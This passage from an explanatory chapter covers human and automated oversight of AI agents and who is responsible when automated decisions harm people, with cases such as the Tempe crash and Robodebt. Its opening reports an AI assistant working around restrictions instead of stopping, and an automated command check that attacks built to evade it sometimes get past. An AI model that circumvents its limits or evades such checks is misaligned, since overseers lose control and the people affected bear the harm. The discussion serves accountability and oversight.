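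Under this arrangement, the council gives up the chance to stop a harmful action that nobody foresaw. The limits also work only if the agent follows them. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the behaviour it disclosed in October involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The council should therefore build its most important limits into the software around the agent. For example, an agent can't close a claim if it has no access to the command for doing so, however it interprets its instructions.

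### Review by another AI system

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also ran an automated check on the dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding human review to the check would have added almost nothing. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for many users, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

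The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It could stop an agent from deleting the council's database, but may let through an email to an old address. In tests after Anthropic strengthened it, the check still missed 7 per cent of attacks designed to get past it. An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent, since different language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

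A user can still end up in the position Bainbridge described. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge a job that has already run into trouble and that they may not have been following.

### Practice and rotation

The remaining option is to keep overseers fit for the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly alternate between doing the task with and without AI. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give overseers a break or retraining when they miss them. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals by one person.

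Deciding one claim in ten by hand, at half an hour each, would take the council's officers 500 hours a year. New officers would learn the job, and the council could compare the officers' decisions with what the agent would have done. The main drawback is the time this takes. Saving time was the reason for using an agent, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cancel this practice first. If experienced users interrupt an agent more because they know how it tends to go wrong, rotating them to other work also wastes that knowledge. Records of who missed which planted error are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use them against the people the scheme was meant to help.

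Deciding claims also doesn't give people practice at finding an agent's mistakes. The planted errors should therefore include cases like the tenant's closed claim, where every step looks acceptable, as well as single commands that are obviously dangerous.

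## Who is responsible when a system contributes to harm

Even a practised overseer will miss some mistakes. The tenant whose claim the council's agent closed, after writing to an old email address, might fall behind with her rent and lose her flat. Her family, a local newspaper and a judge may all ask who is responsible, but the word covers at least four questions:

| Meaning | Question | In the tenant's case |
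|---|---|---|
| Cause | What helped to bring the harm about? | The agent's email, the old address in the file and the landlord's decision to evict |
| Blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | A manager, if she knew that many addresses were out of date and left the agent running |
| Answerability | Who has to explain and justify what happened? | The council, even if nobody was careless |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | The council or its insurer, if the law says so |

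Something can be responsible for harm in one sense but not in another. A storm can cause a death, but nobody blames it. An insurer pays for crashes it had no part in. An eyewitness can explain an accident without being answerable for it, because they don't have to justify it. Accountability requires answerability and also someone who can impose consequences.

So a harm may leave only one of these questions unanswered. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a 2020 European Commission report on self-driving cars that distinguishes gaps in public accountability, blame and compensation. The report also identifies two gaps about the future, one where nobody has a duty to prevent the harm and one where nobody is disposed to take responsibility for it.

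### The argument for a gap

Matthias set out the original argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary products. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, we hold the person who lit it responsible, but if it explodes, we hold the maker responsible. Users learn what a product will do from written or commonly understood instructions, which gives them control of it. Sometimes nobody has control. An engineer steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, isn't to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss.

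A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can no longer tell users exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. Better programming can't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

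Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied a similar argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
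2. The makers and users of a learning system lack that control or foresight for some of the harm it does.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the system itself.
4. Some of that harm still calls for someone to blame.
5. So some harm calls for blame that nobody deserves, which is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow thinks armies owe it even to their enemies to ensure that someone can be responsible for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did it and why. He therefore considers it wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.

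He doubts that human approval would solve the problem for long, because combat is becoming too fast for people. A version of the problem also arises when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who shoots down an aircraft because software labelled it hostile is relying on the label, much as a council officer relies on a score of 72.

### Control over a risk

Sparrow considers the programmers separately from the commander, and gives two reasons why they may not be responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. They may have warned the army that this sometimes happens, in which case the army accepted the risk. And the more the weapon decides for itself, the less responsible the programmers are for its choices, just as parents aren't responsible for what their adult children do.

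An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks officers were responsible in the same way for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks this would not hold for a weapon that really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would no longer determine what it did.

Some philosophers reply that the officer still controls something important. On a demanding test, she controls an outcome if it would happen whenever she gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. When she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region, she doesn't control any particular bombing by this test, because the weapon might have picked another target or none. But she does control whether the weapon could bomb anybody at all, since it stays on the ground unless she gives the order.

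The same is true of the council's original system, which wrongly marks about 200 entitled tenants' claims "refuse" each year. The councillors can't predict which tenants will be affected, but they decide whether any will be. If they know the figure, not having foreseen a particular tenant's refusal is no excuse, and they would need to show that the risk was worth taking.

The families of the dead soldiers may object that they want someone to be responsible for these deaths, not for a risk. But someone who shoots into a crowd is responsible for the person they hit, even if they weren't aiming at anyone in particular. This reply is much weaker when the danger was unknown, because nobody can weigh a risk they had no reasonable way of discovering.

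Some of Matthias's examples involve known dangers. He describes software for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and says that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. But the programmer had control over this trade-off and probably chose well. A healthy patient who is told that she has cancer can ask why the designers made that choice, and they can give her a reason.

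### Blaming the machine

Sparrow argues that to blame something we must be able to imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if we would feel we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot we could wrong in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the army's purpose in building it, which was to avoid risking its soldiers.

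He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the adults who sent him don't fully control him, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. (The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.)

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such a gap exists. In Danaher's summary, either we can trace the harm to people who deserve blame, or there is no fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. Tigard also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines. Christian List goes further and compares certain AI systems to group agents such as companies. That comparison seems more useful for liability than for blame. A company can pay damages and has directors who can change its conduct, while the council's agent has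 neither money nor directors.

It is too hasty to call the demand for someone to blame a mistake. We don't look for someone to blame when a landslide kills people, but a pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers would be guilty. Replacing the pilot with a machine removes the guilty person without making the killing any less wrong. If it also ends the demand for someone to blame, an army can escape blame by replacing its pilots with machines.

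### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. By "responsible" he means answerable. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care but kills a child through bad luck. We'd be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy doesn't disappear, and that we should do the next best thing. For example, a parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take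 them tomorrow or at least apologise.

Other philosophers think people answer only for what reflects their judgement. On David Shoemaker's account, the careful driver has nothing to answer for because there is nothing he should do differently. Baum and colleagues reply that he had an earlier chance to respond to the reasons against killing someone, when he took precautions such as checking his brakes.

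Many people can be answerable for harm that an AI system contributes to. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may have to answer too.

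A victim can't get answers from everyone involved, and picking out one person seems arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that someone of high enough standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Critics object that nobody can become responsible just by saying so. Kiener answers that the volunteer was already answerable and has only given others permission to seek answers from her first.

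Oimann and Tollon (2024) think people in this debate often talk past each other because they don't spell out their assumptions about responsibility. Kiener, however, does address blame, which was what worried Matthias and Sparrow. A responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for how the planets move, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. Kiener argues that if everyone involved gave honest answers, we might not need blame as well, except where those answers revealed that somebody was at fault.

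That seems right for most accidents but harder to accept for Sparrow's bombing. It also depends on the answers being useful. If the evicted tenant hears from nine people who each did their best, she may learn a lot about the council's software and still have nobody who will put things right.

### The wish to punish

In 2016, Danaher described a narrower gap. People who suffer a serious wrong usually want the wrongdoer punished. But a robot that causes harm isn't a suitable target for punishment, and its makers and users may not be guilty enough to deserve it. He called this mismatch the retribution gap, and thought it harder to close than a gap in compensation, because an insurance fund can pay a bereaved family but can't take on guilt for the death. He worried that people would find a scapegoat to punish instead. Some philosophers think retribution is cruel and might see the gap as a chance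 to give it up.

In *Tragic Choices*, Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail one of them whatever she does. She can persuade herself that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with it, or pass it to somebody else, who then has to live with it. Passing it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, though Danaher accepts that some systems make such choices more painful.

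His argument fits cases where either choice is defensible and somebody has to make it. It doesn't fit the tenant's claim, because she was either entitled to the money or not. Even with the ventilator, somebody has to decide what the machine should count, so part of the burden moves to whoever writes the rule. That may be an improvement, since a committee can debate the rule calmly and in public. It could also be an excuse to avoid thinking about the choice. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it in this way, as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement.

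### Blame on the nearest person

People can also be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments disagreed. Public discussion focused far more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with so little practice at flying manually.

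An officer who signs a refusal every thirty seconds could easily end up in this position. The tenant sees her name on the letter but has never heard of the meeting whose minutes name the people who set her workload. Wilson and colleagues warn that talk of a "human in the loop" can let an organisation avoid accountability.

It was hard to identify the people responsible for a harm, beyond the operator, long before AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in the 1990s, adding that people readily blame the computer itself, which ends the search for those responsible even sooner than blaming the operator does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral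 Responsibility* makes the related point that responsibility for failures is harder to assign in more complex systems.

In a case of many hands, the people to blame may exist but be hard to identify, whereas in a true gap there is nobody to blame. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI gap is always either a case of many hands or a case where we have to accept that groups can be responsible as groups. That claim looks too strong if even a perfect investigation could sometimes find nobody at fault. But it describes the two best-documented cases well, and neither was a true gap.

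### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but didn't start slowing the car for another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off Volvo's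 own emergency braking while its software was driving.

Vasquez was looking down at her phone. The board concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been watching the road, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of its drivers, and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings of its drivers. The board also criticised Arizona's lax oversight and listed Herzberg's crossing where she did as a contributing factor.

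In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The safety driver was partly to blame, not simply a crumple zone, because her job was to watch the road and she had several seconds in which to brake. But Uber knew that people lose concentration when a machine drives well for hours, and it removed the second person who might have noticed. Several people shared the blame, but only she was convicted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so payment was the easiest of the four questions to resolve.

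A prosecutor can have good reasons to treat a driver and a company differently. It is usually much easier to prove that one person watched her phone than that a company's many small decisions add up to a crime. This difference explains the outcome, but it doesn't show that the company's managers were any less at fault.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving payments, the software could treat the difference as evidence of a debt.

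Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. Before Robodebt, officials would typically have asked her employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of those checks and left her to disprove the debt, sometimes years later.

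The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it couldn't lawfully base debts on averaging alone. In a later class action, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that ministers approved the scheme in 2015 without hearing of the warning. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the proposal no longer mentioned needing new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, did nothing of substance when she received information that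 exposed the scheme's illegality.

The consequences came slowly. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined in June 2024 to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after an inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

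Robodebt used no machine learning. Its central calculation was a single division, and anyone who had done irregular work could see what was wrong with it. Even so, responsibility remained unclear for years because lawyers, managers and ministers each knew part of what had happened. It took an inquiry that could demand their emails and question them in public to establish the full account.

### How observers divide blame

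Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers.

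The Tempe crash was of this kind, since the driver and the software both failed. The experiment doesn't show that such a prejudice influenced the prosecutors, who had far more evidence than a short story provides.

People do sometimes blame machines readily. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train that either a human or a robot could divert, killing one person to save several others. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more when it didn't. This suggests that a company could deflect some criticism by talking about its software as if it were a colleague, though it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of whether the machine deserves the blame.

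### True gaps and failures to look

Baum and colleagues sort cases of harm involving AI agents by how the user directed the agent and whether the software followed instructions. A user who gave sensible instructions, checked the agent's work and kept improving the instructions owes an explanation for any harm but need not admit fault. A careless user may deserve blame. If the software failed to follow good instructions, its provider must answer for the harm. They also distinguish justifying an action, which means showing that it was not wrong, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but showing that blame would be unfair.

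A true gap in blame requires that a person who did what the system did would deserve blame, that the makers and users tested the system as well as anyone could reasonably expect, that they had good reason to use it despite the risks they knew about, and that they watched for problems afterwards and responded to them. Such cases exist, but they are probably rarer than the debate suggests. Matthias's galloping robot dog doesn't look like one, because a company selling a toy that changes its own way of walking should expect it to run into children.

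Suppose the council tests its software on 5,000 old claims before using it. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the test. Months later, the software refuses a tenant because it misreads a rare kind of bank statement and ignores a letter that clearly shows she is entitled. An officer who ignored that letter would deserve blame, but perhaps nobody does here if the council tested the software reasonably and made sure that refused tenants could quickly reach someone. The council must still explain the refusal to her and make good what she lost.

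If a second tenant loses her rent money to the same fault two months after the first complained, the council can no longer say that nobody could have known about it.

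## Mechanisms that trace a decision to people

A tenant with one refused claim depends on ordinary mechanisms, such as published assessments, office records and appeals, because she can't set up a public inquiry like the one into Robodebt.

Suppose a self-employed gardener is entitled to £500 a month in housing benefit. Her income varies and she has moved twice in the past year, so the council's software gives her a score of 72. An officer signs the refusal after thirty seconds. The gardener may want to know who chose the software, who decided her claim, and why. She will certainly want her rent money, and may want the council to stop making the same mistake.

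### Who chose to use the system?

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out how a system could affect people before putting it into use. Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed versions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official who runs a programme to complete an assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. The directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them.

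The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. Under the 2023 version of the directive, software could make Level I and II decisions alone, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

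Suppose the council used this questionnaire and its software scored 90 points. That is 53 per cent, or Level III, so an officer would have to decide every claim. If the council earned enough points for reducing risk, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That is Level II, where the software could refuse tenants by itself. Because departments assess their own precautions, an official who overrates them could remove the requirement for a human decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk makes a system look safer.

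Canadian departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early on that only one had been published, by the Treasury Board, which issued the directive. By August 2024 departments had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, listed 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of these were for internal use, so most probably didn't need an assessment. The other 14 per cent come to about 57 systems, compared with the 22 published assessments. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and an internal tool can also affect decisions about the public.

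British organisations must carry out a data protection assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and courts can sometimes enforce this requirement. The UK Human Rights Blog describes how the campaigner Ed Bridges won an appeal over South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The court found that the force's assessment was deficient and that the force had not met its legal duty to consider equality. The campaign group Liberty supported Bridges, but few people who are refused a tenancy have that kind of help.

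A public register lists the systems a government uses. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard provides a template for the records, and a senior official in each organisation is accountable for them. The standard has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024. But *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that nobody outside a department reviews its records and that the department faces no penalty for using an unregistered system.

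Departments still registered more tools, going from fewer than ten in 2022 to about 80 by 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* later counted 125 records and reported that, by the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified that March. That claim doesn't cover any tools the departments hadn't identified, or those of the public bodies attached to them.

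In China, a company may be unable to launch a public-facing AI service without registering it. The country's register had 5,822 entries by November 2025, but regulators publish only brief summaries of what companies submit, so officials learn much more from it than the public does.

The gardener will find her council's software on the British register only if the council volunteered a record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages organisations outside central government to take part but doesn't require it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18 per cent of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems. Even where disclosure is required, the public may struggle to find the information. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported this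 problem at many Australian departments and agencies.

A register entry may also be of little use to someone who wants to complain. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Only the US register had a field for how people can appeal, and agencies often left it blank. Canada's register gives little information about the discretion or training of the staff who use each system, and Das and colleagues conclude that it risks offering "visibility without contestability".

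### Who decided this case?

When the law gives a decision to a particular person or body, the power to delegate it to staff doesn't automatically allow them to delegate it to software, as Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025). A council should therefore check that it may lawfully automate a decision before doing so.

If no person made a decision, the person affected may have nothing to rely on. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, but the judges held by two to one that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because no official had considered doing so.

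An officer's name on a refusal gives the gardener someone to ask, but it doesn't show what the officer did. To establish that, the council needs a record of the score, the version of the software that produced it, which documents the officer opened and for how long, and her reasons in her own words. This record would show that she never opened the gardener's accounts. It could also protect her, if it showed that she had doubts but still had 40 more files to clear that morning.

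The record should be made at the time of the decision. Sales says that courts resist new reasons that a public body produces after a challenge. He thinks they may need to be more flexible about automated decisions, because software can't always produce reasons immediately, but that they should still examine later explanations carefully. Even a record made at the time can be worthless if the form comes with "I have considered all the evidence" already filled in, because every officer will appear to have done so.

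English courts also examine what an official knew before deciding. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help, and the court ruled against him.

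Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should extend to AI. (He is not the Aziz Huq who doubts that people have a right to a human decision.) He thinks that when a recommendation strongly influences a decision, officials should make reasonable inquiries about both the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. On that view, the council seems to fail both parts of Diplock's test. The officer asked whether the score was above 70 instead of whether the gardener was entitled to the money, and nobody at the council had asked the firm how often its model is wrong about self-employed people.

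Sales gives a fuller list of what courts should expect an official to have considered:

- whether the system's inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurate the system is in live use;
- how much weight to give to matters the system leaves out;
- how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction.

The officer can't research all of this for every claim, so her managers would have to find it out and tell her, but they may not be able to. *AI in local decision making*, guidance from the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that when councils use outside companies' platforms, their decisions may depend on inputs they don't fully understand.

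Under the Tameside duty, a court won't intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible, but only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Samiul Huq reports that the law professor Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the test can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more that system's reliability matters to the decision. His view is reasonable, but it leaves councils unsure how much they have to know until a court rules.

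The gardener would also have to apply for judicial review, usually within three months, in a court that rarely hears witnesses and doesn't normally order the council to hand over documents. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, has announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. The commission acknowledges that judicial review may not be well suited to such decisions.

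### Why was it decided this way?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer asked the credit agency to explain its assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be.

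The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

This kind of explanation could help the gardener a lot. If the council tells her she would have scored 58 had she not moved house twice, she has a good argument for an appeal, because moving house has no bearing on entitlement. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, though they may take it into account.

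The right also depends on the decision being automated, so a company may avoid it by showing that a person was meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even if a person weighed the case, as long as the organisation based its decision on a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

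Explanations given under Article 86 could still be very thin. A council might write that an officer considered the software's risk score together with the claimant's documents, which describes the system's role but tells the claimant almost nothing. She also can't check whether the officer considered the documents unless the council recorded what the officer opened. Article 86 will probably help few benefit claimants before December 2027, when the rules for high-risk benefits systems start to apply.

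### Can anyone change the decision?

When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the organisation to give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Samiul Huq points out that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it.

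Whether the gardener gets the safeguards therefore depends on what the officer did in those thirty seconds. The council is the first to judge that, and it has the only evidence. If it treats the signature as a human decision, it may never tell her that software scored her claim. Crick notes that people often don't know AI played a part, and argues that the system that monitors decisions should also provide notice, reasons, a way to challenge them, and redress.

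Under housing-benefit law, a refused claimant can ask the council to reconsider or appeal to an independent tribunal, normally within a month, whether or not software was involved. The tribunal can look at her accounts and decide for itself whether she is entitled, so she doesn't need to prove anything about the model. For most people in her position, these options are much more useful than a right to learn how a score works.

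But most people don't appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that in 2023 patients in privately run Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed refusals at least in part. Not all the refusals involved software, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the refusals that patients didn't appeal may have been right more often.

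At those rates, 117 of the council's 1,000 refused tenants would appeal and about 96 would win. Even if all 96 were entitled to the money, the other 104 of the 200 entitled tenants whom the software marks "refuse" would get nothing, and a manager who counted only complaints would miss more than half of the mistakes.

If the gardener asks for human intervention, the council should give her file to a second officer, with the score and the first officer's refusal removed. It should also act quickly, because six months without benefit would leave her £3,000 short, and her landlord may not wait.

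### Who pays?

If the gardener wins, the council pays the benefit it owed her. Her other losses, such as the £900 she would have to pay to move if her landlord evicted her, are harder to recover. English law generally makes an employer pay for legal wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, so she wouldn't normally need to sue the officer personally. But she would have to prove that someone committed such a wrong, and an unlawful decision by a public body doesn't by itself entitle her to damages. She might have a claim under data protection law if the council broke it.

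An organisation can't escape liability by saying its software acted alone. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about a discount for bereaved passengers. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. The case was simple because the customer could point to a false statement and a ticket price, whereas the gardener would have to show that a score led to an eviction.

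Contracts may settle how the council and its supplier share a loss, but the gardener isn't a party to them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Law Pod UK latest episode* (2026), on AI in healthcare, raises the difficulty of relying on contracts to deal with harm from AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less able to find or prevent faults. Councils can negotiate liability before they buy, though a small council may have little bargaining power. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* gives councils questions to ask about equality and data protection.

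The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a manufacturer. It treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use them, but a tenant whose only loss was £500 a month could not.

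The European Commission proposed another directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People in the gardener's position in EU countries therefore still depend mainly on national law and often have to prove a fault inside a system they can't examine.

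Paying only those who win their appeals also gives organisations a weak reason to prevent mistakes. If 104 entitled tenants don't appeal and each loses £500 a month for a year, the state keeps £624,000 that it owes them. The 96 who win get only what they were already owed, so the mistakes save money before the cost of handling appeals is counted.

### Who learns of the failure?

Several American states have passed incident-reporting laws that apply only to the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

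These deadlines are much shorter than the 81 days that passed before Philadelphia's police heard about the false murder tip. But the laws focus on catastrophic risks, so that tip probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, and a wrongly refused housing-benefit claim certainly wouldn't.

Audits can find faults that nobody has reported, but only if someone carries them out. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, which makes the law very hard to enforce from outside.

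A regulator can investigate without waiting for a report. The ICO looked into councils' use of algorithms in welfare and social care and found no evidence that benefit claimants had suffered harm or lost money as a result, according to Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment*. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more so if councils routinely investigated a random sample of refusals, because otherwise the evidence of harm may not exist in a form anyone can find.

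The council can learn most from its own appeals. When a tenant wins, someone should record why the original decision was wrong and whether other claims have the same feature. The manager then needs to see these records and report the errors to the firm that built the model.

### One claim, six mechanisms

Suppose every mechanism works. The council has published an assessment naming its head of benefits as the person who chose the software and approved the threshold of 70. The gardener's letter tells her that software scored her claim, that her two moves raised the score, and how to appeal. She appeals in April, and the council's records show that the first officer never opened her accounts. A second officer reads them without seeing the score and pays her the two months she is owed, plus £40 to cover a late-rent charge. The manager sees that self-employed tenants keep winning their appeals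 and has officers check all 100 refused claims from that group, and they find 59 more mistakes.

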